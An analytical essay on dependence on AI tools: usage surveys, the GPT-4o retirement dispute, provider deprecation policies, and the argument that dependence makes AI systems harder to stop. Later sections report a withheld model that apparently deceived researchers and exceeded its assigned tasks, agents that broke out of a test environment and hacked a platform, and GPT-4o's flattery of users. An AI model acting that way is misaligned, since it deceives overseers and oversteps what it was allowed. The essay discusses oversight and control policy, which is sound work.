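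A strong preference for AI doesn't prove that it is useful. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The Next Web reported that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 in four months, and that its chief operating officer saw no measurable increase in projects or productivity. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees ran up usage to climb it. If people have reorganised their work around a tool that doesn't help them, it is too generous to call their dependence a reasonable adaptation.

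In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question.

METR considers the salary figure weak evidence. It used an AI model to estimate respondents' salaries from their employers and locations, and some respondents offered more than their estimated pay. Employees are also poorly placed to put a price on a tool whose benefits go mostly to their employer. METR suggests that a future survey should take AI away from some respondents for a month, which would make people consider the question more seriously and let researchers find out what respondents can do without AI.

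### How far AI companies have rebuilt their work

AI companies have gone further than most in reorganising work around agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the October median as $2,400. That is two doublings in about two months, consistent with the monthly doubling Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

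By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Without anyone stepping in, they completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of this improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

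OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up to have the most advanced agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The choice was hypothetical, so the answer is a rough sign of how much they value the agents. A company that made this trade would be short of people in an outage, like the insurer that let two claims handlers go.

The clearest sign that OpenAI has reorganised its work is the change in how researchers get help. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could bring experiments that weren't working. OpenAI reported in September that attendance fell during 2026, and that one team stopped holding its sessions so it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Relying on agents saves everyone time as long as the agents work.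 The people who ran the sessions may still know how to help, but the longer researchers go without asking them, the less prepared those people will be if everyone needs help on the same day.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work. OpenAI is an unusual case, since it makes the agent and has every reason to encourage its use. Adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven, but the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. About 27% of users had adopted "skills", which are shared instructions for complex workflows. Organisations that store their procedures this way are also building their work around agents.

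There is some evidence of how much Anthropic would slow down without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for more than half of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would lose more than a fifth of its current pace without it, even if its researchers had lost no skill. A company that would slow down that much would have good reason to keep using AI. However, METR had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

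### When dependence is reasonable

The case for adaptation assumes that the tool will stay available, apart from occasional outages. The analyst who loses two days a year can wait, but she would have to reconsider her dependence if the provider might withdraw the tool permanently, or if the outages tended to fall on her deadlines.

People who depend on a tool also need alternatives for when it is unavailable. OpenAI had some in August, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the training work it analysed, OpenAI allocated 59% less computing power to Astra the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of that cut. Few companies have several advanced models of their own to switch between. Even at OpenAI, using the computing power for other models didn't necessarily complete the work that researchers had planned to do with Astra.

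Finally, dependence is reasonable only if people don't need the skill they have lost to check the tool or to respond when it fails. OpenAI's researchers still need much of their skill. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. Researchers interviewed for the November report also criticised the agents' research judgement, which required judgement of their own. As agents improve, researchers will step in less often and, like Bainbridge's operators, get less practice at it.

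All of these conditions hold for a biologist who has an AI assistant write the code for her charts and has forgotten how to write it herself. The assistant is usually available, and several others could do the same job. She knows her data well enough to notice a chart that looks wrong, and can check a few points against the original measurements. If every assistant were down, she could wait a day or make a plainer chart in a spreadsheet. She therefore has little reason to relearn how to write the code.

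None of them hold for a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent to calculate wages for 3,000 employees under several union agreements. The agent runs on a model that its provider plans to retire. Testing another model with the instructions the company has built up over two years would take weeks, and wages are due every month. The only person who could work out the overtime rules by hand has retired, so if the replacement model applies them wrongly, the company may not find out until employees complain.

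The company doesn't need to train all its payroll staff to work without AI. Two people who can calculate a sample of payslips by hand each month could catch many of the errors, at little cost. But they couldn't pay 3,000 people by hand, and they have no say in when the provider retires the model.

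## The view that users are owed continuity: the GPT-4o dispute

The payroll company can't stop its provider from retiring the model, but the provider may still have duties to it. On this view, a company that encourages people to build their work or lives around a system owes them some protection when it changes or withdraws that system. It might have to give notice, let users choose when to switch, offer a replacement that does the same job, or preserve the old system so someone can run it again.

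The argument rests on an imbalance between providers and users. Users put months of work into adapting to a model, and some confide in it. This benefits the provider, because people are less likely to leave when switching is hard. The provider also decides alone when to retire the model, and can often spare users much of the loss with little effort, for example by announcing the date earlier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) points out that large organisations can often limit their exposure through contracts and technical resources, whereas individuals and small firms usually can't.

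On this view, a provider may retire a model if it gives users time to find a replacement, just as a landlord may end a tenancy but has to give the tenant time to find another home. A provider could reply that its terms let it change the service and that everyone knows software changes. That reply is weaker if the provider has promised something more specific, as OpenAI did over GPT-4o.

### When Replika changed

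An earlier dispute concerned Replika, an app that gives each user a chatbot companion. In February 2023 its developer removed erotic roleplay. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study in which users experienced the change as the death of their companion. The app still worked and the companion kept its name, but these users no longer felt it was the same companion.

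*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard Business School study which found that Replika users were more satisfied with their relationship with the AI companion than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships. About 37% described the companion as a partner. Users reported loss and betrayal after an update abruptly changed its behaviour.

When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, the researcher Jaime Banks found that users' responses depended on what they thought their companion was. Some thought it was portable and tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought it existed only in that app and mourned it. A provider therefore can't assume that a replacement with the same name and a similar manner will satisfy everyone.

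### From replacement to retirement

Unlike Replika, which sold companionship, GPT-4o was a general-purpose model. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no deprecation period. As soon as an account received GPT-5, the older models disappeared, and old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said the aim was to simplify the product.

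Users began protesting within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that four days later the company put it back in the menu for all paying users, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. People with free accounts did not get it back. Altman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

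Even paying users could not be sure that GPT-4o would answer them. In September 2025 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. People who relied on GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be moved to another model when they most wanted GPT-4o.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation, and because they preferred its warmth. OpenAI argued that it now had a replacement ready, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had since improved in personality and creative work and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also argued that nearly everyone had already moved, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day.

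The 0.1% figure probably makes GPT-4o look less popular than it was among those who could choose it. The figure may count all ChatGPT users, most of whom had free accounts and no access to the model. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

Fifteen days hardly counts as plenty of notice. Later in the year, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice before retiring o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose.

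GPT-4o remained available longer in the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. The dates come from OpenAI's announcements and two versions of its list of retirements, the earlier being *Deprecations*.

| Where | Version of GPT-4o | Notice | Removal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The current version | None | 7 August 2025, reversed within days for paying users | None |
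| ChatGPT | The current version | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API | The version used in ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
| API | May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 6 months |
| API | August and November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

After 17 February, people who missed the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT could use a 2024 version through the API, but not the one they had been talking to. OpenAI had kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT and offered the updated version to developers under a separate name. In March 2025 it said it planned to bring the improvements to a fixed, dated version, but according to Wu it had not done so by August 2026.

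### What the campaign asked for

Two studies examined posts on X with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August 2025, the days around the first removal. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% of posts expressed dependence on the model for work, such as relying on it in a business, and 27% expressed emotional attachment. About 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the researchers' ten categories.

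Lai then tested what might have turned individual complaints into a protest about rights. A program searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice, and separately for phrases about rights, consent or having a say. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and in 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% used rights language.

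Lai interprets being forced to switch as a key catalyst for the protest. This is plausible, but the posts are only weak evidence for it. Complaining that OpenAI forced a change is already close to claiming a right, so the two kinds of phrase would tend to appear together whatever had caused the anger.

Wu studied a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. An AI model sorted the posts by topic, the reasons given for keeping GPT-4o, and what users asked for. About 22,900 posts included a reason. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of these, the model's style and response quality in 31%, users' rights in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28%.

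Roughly 27,600 posts contained a demand. In 42% of them, users wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In 46%, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects. Users asked for a fairer transition in about 12%, and for compensation or some other specific remedy in only 1%. If these figures are roughly right, OpenAI could have met many of the demands without running the model any longer.

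These results may be only roughly right, because Wu has not finished checking the coding. So far one person has recoded the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement for the main categories. The demands have not been checked this way. Wu coded the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI plans to remove from the API in January 2027. After that, outside researchers may be unable to repeat the analysis with the same model.

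People who post under a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, and some post often. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each. Both studies therefore help explain why people objected, but neither can show how many GPT-4o users did.

### A tuned process and a lost companion

One person in Lai's sample called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and described losing it without notice as a huge blow. Another had given the model a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both depended on GPT-4o staying available, but they would need different things from OpenAI.

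Businesses that used GPT-4o as part of a process had tuned their prompts to the model's quirks. Even a better model can disrupt such a process, but the business can usually adjust its prompts if it has time. Suppose a small firm uses 40 prompts to write product descriptions, and each takes three hours to test and rewrite for a new model. One person would need 120 hours, or 15 working days. Two weeks' notice would give them only ten working days, while six months would be plenty.

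The firm would also benefit from a period when both models are available, so that it can compare their output on real orders. It also needs to know that the model has changed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved the custom GPTs that used it to newer models, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A firm that missed the announcement would have kept receiving product descriptions from a model it had never tested. In the API, requests to a retired model fail, which is more disruptive but impossible to overlook.

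More time would have helped the person who lost Rui less. Notice would have allowed a goodbye, which one of Lai's posters said they had wanted. But if someone believes that their companion exists only in one model, testing won't find an acceptable replacement. Lai suggests that providers offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Of these, only access to the old model would restore what these users think they lost.

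The two kinds of dependence often occur together. In Lai's sample, 93 of the 192 posts that expressed working dependence also expressed attachment. Wu found that 63% of posts whose writers valued GPT-4o for personalised support or a history of working together also mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. A novelist who has worked on a book with the same model for a year may not know whether they would miss the help or the relationship more.

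### Whether later models were less empathic

Many users said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this with 14 conversations on subjects such as grief, loneliness, panic attacks and self-harm. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's ten messages in each conversation. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini (which OpenAI designed for step-by-step reasoning) and GPT-5-mini, producing 2,100 replies. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

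| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance (p = 0.115), and GPT-4o had the lowest average. The differences in the other two qualities were statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising that someone was in danger, but more likely to give advice that it should have left to a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman considered this result the most critical for safety.

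Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remember GPT-4o as more empathic because its replies varied more, and people remember the occasional very good one. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it has no comparable following. The researchers reply that few people chatted with o4-mini, which may be true, but they had no user data to test it.

The study is a useful check on the claim that newer models became cold, but it has several weaknesses. One of the researchers founded the company that owns the AI judge, and no human experts scored the same replies for comparison. The judge gave all three models high marks for empathy, which left little room to detect differences between them. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than GPT-5.2, which most GPT-4o users had moved to by January.

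The scripted conversations also left out much of what people said they missed. Each one started without months of shared history, and the scripted user never responded to what the model had just said. The empathy score did not cover humour or creative style. People may therefore be upset at losing a model even if its replacement scores just as well on empathy.

### Reasons to let a model go

Providers retire models partly because they are expensive to keep. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) argues that the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A commenter on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned this, saying that OpenAI had something like a hundred models in its API. OpenAI may have been willing to pay more.

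Cost is a stronger reason to retire a model when few people use it. Suppose keeping an old model available costs $3 million a year, however many people use it. That is $30 each for 100,000 users, which many of them might pay, but $3,000 each for 1,000 users. GPT-4o was probably closer to the first case. Even if users cover the bill, though, the provider can't use the same computing power for a new model. If Turley was right that the aim was simplicity, cost is also a poor explanation for GPT-4o's removal in August 2025.

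An old model may also be less safe. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too flattering, and later said that GPT-5 had reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. The self-harm conversation is further evidence of this. If a model regularly misses signs that a teenager is in danger, a duty of continuity can hardly require the provider to keep it available to teenagers. But OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for retiring GPT-4o in January, and it had sold access to the model for the previous five months.

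Some critics think that attachment to GPT-4o was harmful, and that keeping the model available would have prolonged the harm. One of them, Terre, argued that training had made the model prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. He saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem, because the model had pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement.

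The campaign is weak evidence of harm. Patients might also protest if a clinic dismissed a good doctor, so a protest shows that people value something, but not whether it is good for them. Finding out would require comparing how users attached to the model fare with and without it. Many users also objected to portrayals of GPT-4o users as addicted or delusional, or to similar slurs. In Wu's study, such objections appeared in 13% of the posts that made a demand.

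Even if attachment to a model is harmful, that doesn't mean the provider should end it overnight. The more someone relies on a model to cope with depression, the more dangerous suddenly losing it could be. The argument is a better case for a gradual ending, with warning and help finding other support, than for either the removal of August 2025 or indefinite access.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic now promise

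OpenAI's list of retirements and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* both give minimum notice periods for the API. Only Anthropic's policy includes a promise to keep the weights of retired models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it again.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice in the API | 6 months for generally available models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
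| A recent case | 3 months for the last text versions of GPT-4o | 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Access after retirement | Dedicated capacity for some developers | Claude Opus 3 only |
| Weights | No promise in its retirement policy | Kept for at least as long as the company exists |

OpenAI promises more notice than Anthropic but has not always given it. Its policy allows a faster timetable if safety or compliance concerns require one. OpenAI lists no such concern for the last versions of GPT-4o, which appear to be generally available models and so should have had six months' notice. Anthropic has recently given close to the minimum notice it promises, although it gave about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025. It also publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model. For Claude Opus 5.5 this is 22 September 2027, so a customer who starts building on it now can see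 roughly how long it will last.

Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers were especially fond of the model. The company doesn't commit to doing the same for its other models, so access after retirement is a favour to the users of one popular model, and customers can't count on it.

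Keeping the weights is cheap and would let Anthropic bring a model back if it turned out to matter more than expected, but it doesn't help a company that has to pay 3,000 people next week. Users are not Anthropic's only concern. Researchers may want to study old models, and the company thinks models may have interests of their own, so it interviews them before retirement and records any preferences they express. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users who valued a particular model, and Anthropic published a page of advice for them.

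Some GPT-4o users want OpenAI to do more than preserve the model internally. In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, a campaigner proposed that the company publish its weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The campaigner did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the proposal to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. Anyone with suitable hardware could then keep using the model without OpenAI having to run it. But once people had downloaded the weights, OpenAI could not withdraw the model, even if it turned out to be dangerous.

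## The view that dependence makes AI systems harder to stop

The campaigners for GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to have less freedom to withdraw a model. Many people who worry about AI safety want companies and governments to keep that freedom, in case a system that people cannot do without turns out to be dangerous. They argue that dependence weakens the ability to switch a system off, which most plans for managing AI assume.

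The argument has four steps:

1. Oversight of an AI system assumes that someone can pause or withdraw it if it proves faulty. Tests and monitoring achieve little if nobody can act on what they find.
2. Dependence raises the harm that a pause does. If an organisation has no workable fallback, stopping the system also stops the service.
3. Whoever makes the decision will therefore tolerate more risk from the system before stopping it.
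4. The decision-maker keeps the formal power to stop the system but becomes unlikely to use it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third holds only if decision-makers weigh the harm a pause would cause against the risk of carrying on, and the fourth depends on how great that harm becomes.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Someone who weighs costs in this way will stop a system only if the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of interruption. Let p be the probability that the system has a serious fault, H the harm the fault would do if the system kept running, and C the cost of interrupting it. Stopping is worthwhile only if

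pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

C/H is the threshold, the probability of a fault above which stopping is worthwhile. Dependence raises C, and therefore the threshold.

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to process emergency payments, and a serious fault would do £50 million of harm. At first the agency has staff who can process claims by hand. A few years later those staff have left, so an interruption would mean late payments and hurried hiring. In both periods, a test suggests a 5% chance of a serious fault, so the expected harm of continuing to use the system is £2.5 million.

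| | With the staff | After they have left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a two-week interruption | £0.5 million | £10 million |
| Threshold for stopping | 1% | 20% |
| Decision at a 5% chance of a fault | Stop | Continue |
| Expected loss from that decision | £0.5 million | £2.5 million |

The agency isn't reckless to continue without the staff, because an expected loss of £2.5 million is better than a certain loss of £10 million. But the same warning now costs it £2 million more than it would have before the staff left. If the agency made a mistake, it was letting them go without considering this extra cost.

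The effect is larger if the decision-maker doesn't bear all of the harm from a fault. Suppose the agency bears all of the harm from an interruption but only 40% of the harm from a fault, and claimants bear the rest. After the staff have left, the agency has reason to stop the system only if the chance of a fault is above 50%, although the right threshold for everyone together is 20%. While it still had the staff, the same conflict of interest would have raised the threshold only from 1% to 2.5%, so dependence makes it matter much more who decides.

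Real decision-makers rarely know p or H. They can usually see what an interruption would disrupt but not whether the fault exists, which probably makes them more inclined to keep the system running. Fear of blame can have the opposite effect, since an official who ignored a warning may lose their job if the warning was right.

### Authority without an alternative

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines possible routes by which AI could contribute to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these routes is.

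Sienicki and Sienicki consider the common reply that people can simply switch a dangerous AI system off. This reply assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Dependence threatens the last assumption, because disabling a system that finance, medicine or logistics relies on may cause substantial disruption. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but find it increasingly difficult to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. They write that this "can weaken effective control without removing formal authority".

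They therefore ask whether an organisation could reverse its decision to delegate in practice, not just on paper. The company that uses an AI agent to pay 3,000 people may be free to cancel its contract at any time, but that freedom is of little use if nobody there can work out the wages.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't regard this loss of control as inevitable. Independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over can make an interruption less disruptive. They also accept that delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Their reasoning is much stronger for the claim that dependence makes intervention harder than for the claim that people could lose control permanently. They give no example of an organisation that kept a dangerous AI system running for lack of an alternative, so even the first claim rests on reasoning.

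On this view, dependence could make even a completely obedient AI system with a working stop button hard to stop, because people would resist. They might be customers who need the service, colleagues with deadlines, or executives who would have to explain the lost revenue. This differs from the possibility, studied by some AI-safety researchers, that a system might try to keep running because it could not otherwise complete its task. Users' protests were enough to make OpenAI restore GPT-4o, though the company might have refused if it had withdrawn the model over a safety problem.

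### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well at present, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary to them. A government that needs skilled workers, willing taxpayers and loyal soldiers has reason to look after them. States that live mainly on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can give them less attention.

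If AI replaces most human work, governments and companies will need people less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions could then drift away from what people want, and that drift in one area would worsen it in others. For example, companies that profit from AI could use the money to influence regulation. Eventually, people might be unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

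AI also becomes harder to stop as institutions depend less on people. As an organisation relies more on AI, a pause becomes more harmful to it. If it also needs people less, those who want a pause can do less to bring one about. Workers who object to a system can threaten to strike, but they have no leverage if the system can do their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues expect ordinary competition to drive much of this. Firms that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to firms that hand more decisions to AI. Firms and individuals may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can, which makes AI more necessary when it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. The hiring freezes that worry Rohde would be an example.

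Governments could limit how much authority organisations give to AI, but this would often mean giving up some of its benefits. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more benefits a limit rules out, the greater the incentive to get round it. A country that adopts strict limits when others do not may also fall behind economically. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

This can happen without AI systems seeking power, because the cause can be "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk with many agents and no single defining event. This makes it difficult to choose when to stop. Each extra task that an organisation hands over may be harmless, so stopping may never look clearly better than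 waiting a little longer.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stalled, people might remain necessary in many roles and keep the influence that comes with them. This criticism does not apply to the narrower argument about stopping a particular system, since the benefits agency already depends on an existing system.

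### Stopping a model before anyone relies on it

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was meant for ChatGPT and Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In internal tests it tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding the model back. Beaumont (2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

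Customers lost nothing they already had. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. No outside business had tuned its prompts to GPT-6.1 Astra or cut staff because of it. Customers also didn't wait long for a newer model, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

If OpenAI had discovered the same behaviour after a year of public use, stopping would have been far more disruptive. Firms would have had to test replacements in a hurry, and some would have had too few staff to cope in the meantime. But continuing would also have done more harm, because more people would have been exposed to the fault. If twice as many agencies use a system, C and H may both double, leaving the threshold unchanged. A system therefore doesn't necessarily become harder to stop as more people use it, but it does if each of them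 becomes less able to manage without it.

Stopping a model before release still carries commercial risk. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that pauses in that position risks losing customers and investors to its rival. OpenAI's decisions in August and September show that commercial pressure doesn't always keep a developer from stopping, at least while the public can't yet use the model. But a developer's own staff may start to rely on a model before it is released.

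A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. Altman made this point when OpenAI delayed a downloadable model in the summer of 2025, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a model when few people depend on it, but not that the company would have failed to stop the same model later. Showing that would require a comparable case in which a provider found similar behaviour in a model that many organisations already needed.

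### What the EU's AI Act requires

The law can give people the power to stop a system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

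Article 14 therefore deals with misplaced trust in a system's answers and with the formal power to interrupt it, but it doesn't require the organisation to be able to manage afterwards. A "safe state" refers only to the condition of the system. The benefits agency's software could halt without damaging any records and still leave claimants waiting for their money. An employee may also be free to ignore the system's output, but she can't easily use that freedom if she then has to process 300 claims by hand before the end of the day.

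The operational-resilience rules that Shelby describes also require financial firms in Britain and the EU to prepare for failures. Together with a stop button, such rules give a firm the authority to interrupt a system and a reason to make sure it can cope with the interruption.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Organisations therefore have at least about another year to build their work around systems that may lack these features.

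### When a high cost of stopping is acceptable

Stopping an AI system can do great harm simply because the system is useful. If it helps a hospital find cancers earlier, more patients will die when it is switched off, even if the doctors are as skilled as they ever were. This harm comes from losing the system's help, and the hospital could avoid it only by never using the system. Dependence adds to the harm when the hospital can no longer work as well as it did before it adopted the system.

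The added cost may be worth accepting. Suppose the benefits agency saves £3 million a year by not employing people to process claims by hand, and gets a warning like the one above once every ten years. Over those ten years it saves £30 million, and the warning costs it £2 million more than it would have if the agency had kept the staff. On these figures the agency was right to let the staff go, though the claimants who bear some of the harm may disagree.

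Dependence also matters less when the possible harm is enormous. If a fault could cause £5 billion of harm, the agency should stop the system at any probability above 0.2%, even without the staff. A careful decision-maker would therefore still stop a system that threatened a catastrophe. This is only partly reassuring, because people find it hard to agree on whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is 0.1% or 1%, and the organisation making the decision would bear only a small part of the harm.

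Authorities sometimes halt services that many people rely on. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, although airlines had built their schedules around it, and the American grounding lasted 20 months. The Pentagon has ordered the removal of Claude despite relying on it. Such cases count against the idea that people never stop a system they need, but they are compatible with people tolerating more risk before they stop it. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash, more than four months after the first, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Airlines also had other aircraft, which made the grounding less disruptive.

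Decision-makers can sometimes pause some activities while continuing others. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. It paused only the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also paused much of its model development for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to a news report by Seetharaman. In September, it paused the training of its most advanced models. These pauses affected development, so customers could keep using the models they already had.

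The benefits agency might similarly be able to stop using AI for complicated claims only. Suppose this would cost £1 million and prevent 80% of the harm from a fault. If the chance of a fault is 5%, the partial pause prevents £2 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile even though a full stop is not.

An agency can also go back to an earlier version of the system. OpenAI did this when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flattering, and users could still use the model. A rollback works only if the earlier version is still available and doesn't have the same fault, just as a partial pause works only if the fault is mostly confined to the part that stops. If the fault affects every version and every kind of claim, the agency must again choose between a £10 million interruption and continuing to use a system it has reason to distrust.

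## Do people perform worse after losing AI than if they had never used it?

Supporters of the skill-erosion view expect people's performance after losing an AI system (L) to be worse than that of comparable people who never used one (N), while supporters of the adaptation view expect people to lose mainly the system's help.

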